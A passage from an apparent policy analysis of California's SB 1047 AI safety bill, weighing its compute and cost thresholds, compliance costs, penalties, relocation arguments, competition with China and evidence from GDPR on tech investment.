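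A simpler approach, leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks, and they resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That is 1,500 times the 200,000 tokens that OpenAI had said could begin to change a model's behaviour, although the two figures come from different models and measure different things.

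This experiment partly addresses CalChamber's example of a third party who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that its developer had left out. The third party can still try, but needs much more data and effort. One of the organisations behind the research was EleutherAI, which had told Wiener in 2024 that assurances about derivatives would be difficult if not impossible to give.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get around the filtering. The models were also small, and larger ones may infer more of the missing information. Even so, filtering added less than 1% to the computing cost of training, and OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data for gpt-oss. Under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, a developer that skipped such a cheap precaution before posting its weights would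 have trouble defending itself, even if most of its rivals had skipped it too. Filtering offers much less protection against cyberattacks, because breaking into a network takes largely the same knowledge as writing and debugging ordinary software.

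## How large were the costs and penalties, and would startups have borne them?

More than 140 AI startups, including firms in healthcare and finance, backed Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Few of them, if any, could have paid for a $100 million training run. But startups were raising more money and training larger models, and they and their investors worried that a limit only the largest companies could reach in 2024 might soon apply to ordinary ones. Those companies would need lawyers, auditors and security staff before they had a product to sell, while Google and Microsoft already employed them. A mistake could lead to a penalty of tens of millions of dollars or, in the drafts before August, a criminal charge against the officer who signed the paperwork.

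### Would technology have overtaken the threshold?

Andreessen Horowitz claimed that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million. It cited the many startups, including several of its own, that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted only the computing used to train a single model. Mistral, a French startup the firm had backed, had raised far more than $100 million by July 2024, when it released Mistral Large 2. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training this model took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the bill's compute threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of that summer, cost "a few $10M's to train", according to Dario Amodei.

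The firm also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded one of the bill's thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations, and that none had 16 months earlier. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The three models were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. Their developers had trained them from scratch, and the threshold for that was 10^26 operations.

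Andreessen Horowitz argued more persuasively that SB 1047's thresholds would become outdated. The firm compared them to US export restrictions in the 1990s, which covered "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. A threshold based on compute alone probably would have aged as badly, but SB 1047 also had a dollar threshold, so it would not have covered models that became cheap to train.

The Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run. The time needed for 10^26 operations is therefore

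10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $139 million. At $1.44 an hour it costs $100 million, and at any lower price a developer has to use more than 10^26 operations before the bill applies.

| Price of a chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Compute above which the bill applies |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
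| $0.72 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 |
| $0.36 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 |

The bill covered a model only if it passed both a compute test and a cost test, so cheaper computing would have removed models from its coverage. A faster chip at the same hourly price would have had the same effect as a cheaper one. Brookings explained that the Legislature added the cost test so that small companies could use large amounts of compute once it became cheap.

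Higher spending, however, would increase the number of covered models. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the cost of the hardware behind the largest training run grows about threefold a year. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right that the number would rise, but it would rise because more companies were spending over $100 million to train one model, and a company that can spend that much is not small in the usual sense.

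The International Center for Law & Economics and its co-signers had the opposite complaint, that a company that trained a covered model would be regulated "in perpetuity" while a competitor could train a similar one six months later and have no duties. They were right that this could happen. If Alder used slightly more than 10^26 operations at $2 an hour, its model would be covered. A rival that did the same at $1.20 would spend about $83 million and its model would not be covered. This is unfair to Alder and leaves a gap in safety if the two models are equally dangerous. The threshold also favoured latecomers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that technology would bring startups under the bill.

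The startup objection is strongest for fine-tuning. Andreessen Horowitz correctly noted that under the July draft, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became a developer, however little they spent. But the firm overstated the rule when it added that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because smaller changes left the original developer responsible. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $42 million at $2 a chip-hour, or $10 million at 48 cents. In August, $10 million became the minimum fine-tuning cost for the law to apply. A startup that spent slightly more than that would have had all the same duties as Google.

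For this to happen, the startup would have needed a covered model to fine-tune, and in mid-2025 almost none were suitable. The largest open-weight model then on Epoch AI's list was Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A startup could also have paid a large developer to fine-tune a hosted model, but few customers spend $10 million on that.

### Which models would have been covered?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 operations in training, and it estimated that only two of them used more than 10^26. It later named a third, Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and still listed it as the largest in 2026. The table shows what training these models and three smaller ones would cost at $2 a chip-hour.

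| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Estimated cost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | $690 million | Yes |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | $640 million | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | $210 million | Probably |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | $89 million | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | $53 million | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 | $29 million | No |

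That makes three models from two developers, but some of the estimates are weak. Epoch calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true number could be as low as 5 × 10^25 operations, in which case the bill would not cover the model. When developers disclose too little, Epoch often infers compute from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were too low by that much, the bill would cover that model too.

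The true number in late 2026 is almost certainly higher, because developers have released many models since then without saying how much compute they used. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. These projections don't account for cost. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, a training run that costs $100 million now will cost $24 million in four years, and many of those 200 models will fall below the dollar threshold.

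The bill would have covered far fewer companies than models. Epoch AI tracks the computing power of five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Most or all of them have probably trained a model that passes both tests, and a few Chinese companies may have too. Three of the five began as startups within the past eleven years, and xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok-3. So the bill would have covered some startups, but only those that had raised billions of dollars.

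### What would compliance have cost?

The opponents described the cost of compliance without estimating it. Chamber of Progress warned of "substantial upfront investment in compliance and monitoring infrastructure", and the International Center for Law & Economics called compliance "expensive and time-consuming". Andreessen Horowitz's fourteen-page letter has no dollar figure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was just as vague in calling the requirements "not onerous".

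If Alder assigned ten people to testing, documentation and reporting at a full cost of $400,000 each, and paid $1 million for its annual audit, it would spend $5 million a year. That is 3.3% of the $150 million it spent on computing for its training run. It is less than 1% of the cost of Grok 4, but nearly half of what a company at the $10 million fine-tuning minimum would have spent. The salaries and audit fee are guesses. If the true figures were four times as high, Alder's cost would rise to about 13% of its computing bill, a serious expense but not one that would stop a company that can raise $150 million.

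Some of this spending would have happened without the bill. Wiener argued that the large labs had already promised to do the safety testing, and the Assembly committee noted that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures those labs claimed to follow. For OpenAI or Anthropic, the additional cost would mainly have been the audit, record-keeping and lawyers. A newcomer without a safety team would also have had to pay for the testing and risk assessments.

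Delaying releases might have cost developers more than paying staff. If a model earns $200 million a year, postponing its release by a month to repeat a test costs about $17 million in revenue. Nobody can say how often the bill would have caused such delays, because careful developers already postpone releases and others might have ignored the duty.

These costs are the basis of the charge of "regulatory capture", meaning that companies have shaped a regulation to serve their own interests. Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture" because large companies could more easily pay for compliance and could use their lawyers and lobbyists to influence the definitions. Wiener answered that Meta and Google opposed the bill, according to Tech Brew's *California's AI safety bill has divided the tech industry*. Their opposition is good evidence that they did not write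 the bill for their own benefit, but it could still have protected them from competition even though they disliked it.

Midha's argument has some force for a company trying to join the frontier. A challenger planning its first $110 million model would have paid roughly the same fixed costs as Google, with far less revenue to cover them, and might have kept its model just under $100 million to avoid them. But the computing is a much bigger barrier, and a company that could raise $110 million for it could probably raise another $5 million.

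Chamber of Progress made a weaker version of the argument, saying that the bill favoured large companies by putting heavier duties on developers of new models than on developers of "derivative" ones. Most startups build on someone else's model, so they would have benefited most from this difference.

Startups might still have paid indirectly, because large developers could have passed on their costs through higher prices. If those costs were $5 million a year, spread over all of a frontier developer's customers, the price increase would have been hard to notice. Developers could not have passed on their legal liability, because the bill voided contracts that shifted it to customers.

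Andreessen Horowitz also feared the loss of trade secrets, since competitors could use a public records request to obtain developers' confidential reports to the state. The final bill exempted safety protocols and audit reports from the California Public Records Act.

### Penalties, damages and court orders

Under the final text of SB 1047, a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. The maximum rose to 30% for any later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. Alder could have owed up to $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. For a company that had trained a model the size of Grok 4, the limits would have been about $69 million and $208 million.

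Andreessen Horowitz called these penalties "massive". They would have been large for a startup, but only a company that had spent $100 million training a model, or $10 million fine-tuning one, could have owed them. The June version of the bill based the percentage on the whole cost of developing the model except labour, which was somewhat broader than the base in the final version.

Damages could have been far larger than the penalties. The bill set no limit on them, and its $500 million threshold for damage from an attack was 50 times the largest first penalty on a $100 million training run. The state could also have sought punitive damages, which in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud. If a company had set up a subsidiary to escape liability, the court could have made the parent pay.

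The requirement of harm or an imminent threat did not apply to everything that the Attorney General could ask for:

| Remedy | Limit | Does the text require harm or an imminent threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty on a developer for breaking the safety rules | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | Yes |
| Civil penalty on a cloud provider or auditor | $50,000, then $100,000; at most $10 million for related violations | No |
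| Penalty for silencing or punishing a whistleblower | Set by the Labor Code | No |
| Damages | None | Not expressly, but damages compensate for a loss |
| Injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) | None | No |

People on both sides described the Attorney General's powers inaccurately. Wiener and Brookings both overstated how long the state would have had to wait before suing. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* likewise said that the amendments limited "civil actions" to cases of harm, imminent threat or interference with whistleblowers, although it added that the Attorney General could seek an injunction. Andreessen Horowitz wrote as if the Attorney General could order a shutdown, but only a court could do that.

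Part of the confusion may come from the bill's history. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the June draft allowed the state to obtain a full shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but to seek civil penalties without either. The August amendments applied this limit to civil penalties instead, and left it out of the clause on injunctions. They also deleted explicit references to shutting down or erasing a model, though the court could still grant any relief it considered appropriate.

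An injunction before any harm occurred would have been hard to get. Calvin explained that California courts grant one only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. The state would have had little chance of stopping Alder from releasing a harmless model over a late report, but a strong case if Alder was about to post the weights of a model that had failed the company's own weapons tests. Even a short court-ordered delay could hurt a startup waiting to launch its first product more than a penalty would, so Andreessen Horowitz had some reason to worry about injunctions.

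### How much of the liability was new?

Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller" than what tort law already imposed, and that startups would face nothing new. Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was limited. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), in which the California Supreme Court said that people generally can't sue for negligence over purely financial losses that arise from a contract. Most software companies have contracts with their users, so the firm thought this rule protected them from most claims.

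The rule protects a developer whose model gives a customer bad financial advice. It would not help much if a weapon killed or injured many people, because they would have suffered more than a financial loss and most would never have signed a contract with the developer. The firm's argument is stronger for a cyberattack. If an attack on a power grid forces thousands of businesses to close for a week, much of the $500 million in damage could be lost income, which courts are often reluctant to award even to plaintiffs who had no contract with the defendant.

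Wiener was right that far more people can sue under tort law than could have sued under SB 1047. But the bill left every existing claim in place, so a covered developer would have faced both kinds of liability, along with penalties, audits and injunctions that an ordinary negligence claim does not bring. The bill would have changed nothing for a startup below the thresholds. It could already be sued for negligence, and a company with little money has good reason to fear such a suit with or without a law on frontier models.

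### Could founders have gone to jail?

The June draft required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied with the safety rules. The certificate covered the same subjects as the later statement of compliance, including the risk that the safety protocol would fail. Perjury is a felony in California, with a sentence of up to four years.

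Y Combinator based its jail claim on this clause and said that "no other product in the world" faced such a standard (quoted in Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento*, 2024). Wiener replied that the clause punished only intentional lies, and that the law already punishes such lies on tax returns and driver's licence applications.

Andreessen Horowitz answered more carefully than Y Combinator had in its letter. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" but said the legal standard was willfulness, meaning a person is willing to do the act and knows the relevant facts. Its main concern was that officers would be swearing to judgements, because nobody can measure the risk that a safety protocol will fail. An officer would have to decide which dangers to mention and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving out "some dire consequence".

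The fear of perjury charges was exaggerated, because an officer would have had to know that the statement was false, and Brookings noted that prosecutors rarely bring such charges and even more rarely win them. An officer who honestly thought a danger too remote to mention would not have been guilty. One who certified that the risk was low after reading an internal report that it was high might well have been, but that officer would have lied to the state about a possible catastrophe.

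Y Combinator's claim was therefore false, even for the draft it attacked. But some of the bill's defenders overcorrected. Lovely's *Lies and deception* criticised a16z for saying that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability" without mentioning that this applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. In fact, only the criminal liability required such a lie.

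The chance of a prosecution was small but not zero. Brookings reported a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. The newsletter From the New World, which opposed the bill, quoted a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that the wider perjury law could cost counties "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for incarceration. That estimate is consistent with a few convictions, but it isn't evidence that anyone would be convicted for an honest mistake.

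Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited a study of financial disclosures in which analysts made worse decisions when companies disclosed too much. This objection did not depend on the threat of jail, and it applied almost as well to the final bill's statements of compliance.

The Legislature removed the perjury clause in August. The bill's final text had no specific penalty for a false statement of compliance and relied on existing law, although Fortune (2024) reported that the amended bill replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one.

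## Could a developer escape the duty by leaving California?

Y Combinator predicted in its letter that AI developers would try to escape the bill's rules by leaving California, because companies elsewhere would be "free from this burden as written", which created "a massive incentive to move". Chamber of Progress expected tech companies to "flee the state" and take their tax revenue with them. Google told lawmakers that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). On 21 August OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere".

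This prediction of innovation flight depends on four claims:

1. The duty would make it more expensive to develop a frontier model in California.
2. A company could avoid that expense by leaving.
3. It would save more than it cost to leave.
4. Companies would therefore leave, or founders would start the next ones elsewhere.

The first claim is true, although the expense was probably modest for a company that could afford to train a covered model. OpenAI did not argue for the second or third in its letter. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a commentary on the bill, also complained that neither OpenAI nor Representative Lofgren had explained why companies would leave. OpenAI did object to state agencies overseeing weapons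 risks, but not to the bill's requirements for developers. Andreessen Horowitz argued its case in more detail, and disagreed with Wiener mainly over the second claim.

### The missing link to California

In his letter of 1 July 2024, Wiener called the relocation claim false. He wrote that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California "regardless of where they're located", just as the state's data privacy law does. A lab could escape the duty only by giving up business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy. Wiener was still making this point in late August, when he called the prediction that developers would leave a "tired argument" (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*).

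Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no such rule, and it was right. The California Legislature's final text defines a "developer" as a "person" that trains a covered model or spends enough on fine-tuning one, and a "person" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Neither definition mentions California. The privacy law that Wiener cited expressly covers companies that do business in the state. So did a climate disclosure bill described in National Law Review's *California Greenhouse Gas Emissions Bill Advances Despite Substantial Opposition*. The Legislature could have added the same words to SB 1047 in August, after Andreessen Horowitz pointed out the omission, but it didn't.

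Andreessen Horowitz concluded from this gap both that the bill unlawfully regulated companies with no connection to California and that companies could avoid it by leaving the state. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but these conclusions can't both be right. If the bill covers a Texas company with no Californian customers, a developer can't avoid it by moving there, and if it covers only what happens in California, it doesn't overreach.

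A court would have had to choose a reading, and *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) suggests how. The Supreme Court of California presumed that a state law does not apply to events outside the state unless the Legislature clearly meant it to, or a court can reasonably infer that it did. The court also said it would avoid a reading that raised serious constitutional questions if the words allowed another. Oracle had not paid overtime to some instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona. The court held that California's overtime rules covered the days they worked in California, but it would not apply the state's unfair competition law to their work elsewhere just because Oracle had decided their pay mostly at its Californian headquarters.

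In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a brokerage's Atlanta branch had recorded telephone calls with Californian clients without their knowledge, which Georgia law allowed. The Supreme Court of California held that the clients could seek an order against future recordings under California's stricter law, but could not recover money for past ones. The court explained that a company operating in many states ordinarily has to follow the law of each.

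On this reasoning, a court would probably have applied SB 1047's release duties to anyone who offered a covered model to Californians. If Alder moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers, those duties would still apply.

The duties before training would have been less certain to apply. If Alder's staff and computers were all in Texas, it could have argued that California could not regulate how it secured its weights or when it wrote its protocol. The state would have answered that these steps are what make the released model safe, and that the Legislature asked courts to construe the bill liberally. Wiener's letter would have helped the state very little, because California courts rarely treat one legislator's statements as proof of the Legislature's intent. Even if Alder had won this argument, it would have been unwise to go without a protocol, since a court would have judged its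 care before release partly by the protocol.

Wiener was therefore probably right about which developers the bill would have covered, but he described a likely court ruling as if it were already in the bill's text.

### Four ways to leave

A company could respond to the bill by moving in several senses, and they differ greatly in cost.

| Response | Main cost | Would it end the duty? |
|---|---|---|
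| Move the headquarters | New offices and some executives' goodwill | No |
| Move the research staff | Losing researchers who refuse to go | Not while Californians can use the model, though the duties before training might lapse |
| Withhold the model from Californians | Lost sales | Not while the company develops or uses the model in California |
| Found the next company elsewhere | Harder hiring and fundraising | Not if it serves Californians |

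To escape the duty, a company would probably have had to do all its work on the model outside California and also keep the model out of the state.

Incorporating outside California would not have freed a developer from the duty, although OpenAI quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions". OpenAI and Anthropic were already Delaware entities with their main offices in San Francisco. Dario Amodei dismissed threats to relocate as a negotiating tactic, according to the interview summary in Video Highlight's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047*.

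Lofgren also warned, more plausibly, that companies might "simply not release models in California". Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had just held back AI products from the European Union. But both companies kept doing business there, and the news report the firm cited for Apple concerned a possible delay under an EU competition law. Withholding a model from one American state would also be difficult, because anyone in Los Angeles can download posted weights, and a business in Ohio may build a hosted model into software it sells in California.

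Withdrawing from California would also be expensive. Suppose Alder earns $200 million a year from its model, a tenth of it in California. Withdrawing would lose $20 million a year in sales and save the $5 million a year we earlier assumed compliance would cost. On those figures, Alder would gain by withdrawing only if California provided less than 2.5% of its revenue. Fear of a ruinous lawsuit or long delays could change the answer. But if Alder already operates outside California and needs another month of testing to satisfy the state, it could release the model elsewhere first. It would then lose about $1.7 million in Californian sales, so a late release there is much more likely than a permanent withdrawal.

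Andreessen Horowitz had a better point when it objected that the bill applied to developers "even if they never commercialize" a model. A pure research lab has no Californian customers to lose, so it could end the duty by moving its work out of California. Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024 with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. If it had trained a covered model, it could have done so from Israel, though its main difficulty would have been persuading its Californian researchers to move.

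### Why developers stay close together

OpenAI's letter said the bill might destroy California's position as home to "AI's biggest players" and a thriving group of smaller companies. Having so many AI companies in one place is also the main reason to expect them to stay. A researcher in San Francisco can change employers without moving house, so more researchers are willing to live there, and a lab can fill a specialised job quickly. California refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses, so those researchers can also leave to found a rival. Investors settle nearby to meet these founders. More than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised money since 2020, according to NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024).

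Each company in such a cluster benefits from the others' presence. If Alder leaves alone, it loses those benefits while its rivals keep them, and the rivals will be willing to hire anyone who won't move. Suppose Alder has 200 researchers and 20 refuse to move. Replacing them at $1 million each would cost $20 million, as much as four years of compliance.

California's pull is weaker on people who have not yet settled there. A founder in London or New York might be undecided about moving to San Francisco, and a lab can open a new team in any city where it has an office. A small extra cost could change either decision. If enough of them choose another city, hiring there gets easier and the next founder has more reason to follow. These losses are hard to detect because people rarely announce that they have decided not to come.

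SB 1047 gave such founders little reason to leave, since the duty would have applied to them anywhere once they served Californians. But a founder who trusted Y Combinator's letter might still have chosen Austin in the mistaken belief that the duty wouldn't apply there. Andreessen Horowitz argued that California already had a reputation as a difficult place to run a business, and noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost tech jobs between 2022 and 2023. Wiener thought San Francisco had come "roaring back" from earlier predictions of its decline. Evidence from other laws is needed to determine whether regulation has actually driven technology companies away.

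### Would the duty have helped China?

American developers were unlikely to move to China. Andreessen Horowitz worried more that they would stay at home and fall behind. It wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and called this "the worst time" to add new burdens. Two years later, the investor David Sacks, who had become President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, made a similar argument. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quoted his warning that an AI regulator would create "long queues" of models awaiting approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China".

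Competition with China is a good reason to reject SB 1047 only if the duty would noticeably slow American developers and their Chinese rivals would not face a similar delay. The American lead must also be small enough for the delay to matter, and losing some of that lead must be worse than the catastrophes the duty would prevent.

Sacks's queues would not have existed under SB 1047, because developers did not need the state's permission to release a model. Wiener's reply that the large labs had already promised this testing applies here too, and OpenAI wrote in its letter that its voluntary commitments had "reinforced our existing practices". Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, wrote that compliance with such commitments had been "less than perfect". A lab that was breaking its promises would have lost more time, but only on testing it had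 already promised to do. Wiener's reply does not address the fear of lawsuits, which could still have caused delays.

OpenAI used China as an argument for federal rules. That argument doesn't count against a duty of care itself, since a federal duty with the same content would slow American labs just as much.

Since August 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. *AI 140 Trying to Hold the Line* argued that China was already "vastly more restrictive" than any relevant American proposal. China's rules are largely about political content, so they do little to prevent catastrophes, but they still take up developers' time. SB 1047 would probably also have applied to a Chinese company that offered a covered model to Californians, though the Attorney General would have struggled to collect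 a penalty from a firm with no American assets.

Andreessen Horowitz was right that the gap between the countries was small. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* reported that, on a leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 but by only 1.7% in February 2025. Epoch AI, using a broader index of benchmarks, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. Chinese companies kept this close without an American duty of care to help them, though it is harder to say whether one would have sped them up.

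If the duty had delayed every American release by a month, a seven-month lead would have shrunk to six months and stayed there, because each new model would be late by the same amount. The lead could keep shrinking, however, if the delay also slowed research. Developers increasingly use each model to help build the next, and they could not have used a new model in their research until they had assessed the risks. If waiting a month to use one model postponed its successor by a week, the lead would shrink by roughly another month every four generations. This slowdown in research is a better reason to worry about China than Sacks's queues, and it becomes more serious as AI does more of the research.

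The bill would also have helped protect the lead, because its security rules covered theft by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services. If one of them copied Alder's weights, China could gain seven months in a day, far more than Alder would have lost by testing the model for another month.

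## Has regulation driven technology firms away, in California or elsewhere?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-studied case of a law that may have driven technology investment away. It took effect on 25 May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's annual revenue, whichever is larger. It applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so relocating is not enough to escape it. Similarly, a developer probably could not have escaped SB 1047's release duties by moving to Texas.

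### European startups after 2018

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) used data from 2014 to 2019 to compare venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States and in a group of other countries that included Canada, China, Israel and India. It used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in Europe after the law and subtracts the change elsewhere over the same period. This should remove the effect of anything that affected startups everywhere, such as a worldwide fall in interest rates.

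After the GDPR took effect, the EU had 26.1% fewer monthly deals than it would have had if it had followed the American trend. If both places had started with 100 deals a month and America had risen to 110, Europe would have had about 81. The comparison with the other countries gave a similar result. European and American deals had followed similar trends before the EU adopted the law in 2016, and *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found much smaller effects between its adoption and the day it took effect. This timing suggests that the law caused the drop.

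Young companies did worst. The shortfall was 30.3% for startups up to three years old and about 31% for those that relied heavily on data, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). It was larger in the first six months than in the next six. Jia and colleagues also found 17.8% fewer first funding rounds, and that distant investors retreated most:

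| Where the investor was | Fall in number of deals | Fall in amount per deal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the EU | 22.2% | 41.9% |
| In another EU country | 15.8% | 35.8% |
| In the startup's own country | 12.1% | 28.1% |

They suggested that local investors could better judge what compliance would cost and how strictly regulators would enforce the law. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, later added a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on personal data and industries that don't. A European recession would hurt both, so this design better isolates the law's effect. In the data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

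Opponents of SB 1047 could fairly cite these studies, because investment fell in the EU after it passed GDPR even though firms could not avoid the law by moving. But the drop in European deals does not by itself show that startups left, since deals also disappear when startups fail or are never founded.

The American comparison may also exaggerate the loss. If Europe and America each had 100 deals a month and ten moved from European to American startups, Europe would have 90 and America 110. Europe would then be 18% below America, although it had lost only 10% of its deals. The similar result for the other countries suggests that this problem was not large.

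### Google's missing apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3.3% of use, so most people would hardly have missed them. The fall in new apps mattered more, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, and extra costs can therefore deter them from making successful ones as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get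 from apps, assuming that the decline lasted and that GDPR caused all of it.

The researchers admitted that they had no proper comparison group. In the year after GDPR, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from each of six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India. GDPR may have driven out apps worldwide, or the exits may have had another cause.

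Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) blamed Google for the disappearance of Android apps around the time of GDPR. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to support newer versions of Android, and the researchers argued that it then purged old and low-quality apps for the first time in the store's ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, about two months before GDPR took effect, which looks much more like a decision by Google than like thousands of developers giving up separately. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law.

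Janßen and colleagues found that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely as other apps to leave Google's store in the quarter after GDPR took effect (29.7% against 15.6%). But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, so the difference may not be due to GDPR. Their evidence on new apps is stronger, because entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's removals could not have affected. Of the 650 German app developers they surveyed, one in eleven said they had chosen not to launch a finished app because of GDPR.

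The law therefore probably discouraged some new apps, but the study gives little support to the idea that it drove developers away. European developers were about as likely to leave the store as developers in Asia.

### Would a few large developers react the same way?

Most of the companies GDPR affected were small. A law's fixed costs, such as legal advice and record-keeping, take a larger share of a small company's money. The average pre-seed round, usually a startup's first outside investment, was about $276,000 in the spring of 2026, according to Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted*. Spending $50,000 on compliance would use up 18% of that. Alder's assumed compliance bill of $5 million a year was 3.3% of what it spent on computing for one model. Under GDPR, even a startup with no revenue could be fined up to €20 million, while SB 1047's penalties would have applied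 only to companies that had spent heavily on computing and to their cloud providers and auditors.

SB 1047 would also have affected local firms differently from GDPR. A new European company usually sells to Europeans first, so GDPR covered most of its customers from the start, while an American rival could grow at home before dealing with it. A frontier developer sells to the whole country at once, so SB 1047's release duties would have applied to a lab in Austin as early as to one in San Francisco.

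Jia and colleagues warned that their results are hard to generalise to other places and laws. Their explanation for why foreign investors pulled back may still be relevant, because "reasonable care" would have left investors unsure what the law required. But many of the investors in California's AI companies are nearby, and in Europe nearby investors pulled back least.

The European studies may understate the danger to California. Losing one of five leading developers would matter far more than losing a million apps that few people used, and companies can move between American states much more easily than across the Atlantic. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that strict regulation does not explain why Europe trails the United States in technology. A summary of the article attributes the gap instead to Europe's fragmented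 market, capital markets, bankruptcy laws, immigration policy and rigid labour rules. Most of the corresponding American advantages are national, so they would not keep a company in California if Texas offered a better deal.

Nearly 30% of the startups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth more than $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The figure comes from a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which geekway quotes in *European Competitiveness, and How Not to Fix It*. But GDPR, the EU's privacy law, was in force for less than four of those fourteen years. geekway also describes a gap of around 80% between American and European venture funding, so a founder who needs $200 million has a good reason to move to America regardless of privacy law.

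### Features held back from Europe

A company can also stay in a market but withhold a product from it. Meta and Apple both did this in 2024, and Andreessen Horowitz cited their decisions as evidence that developers might cut off California.

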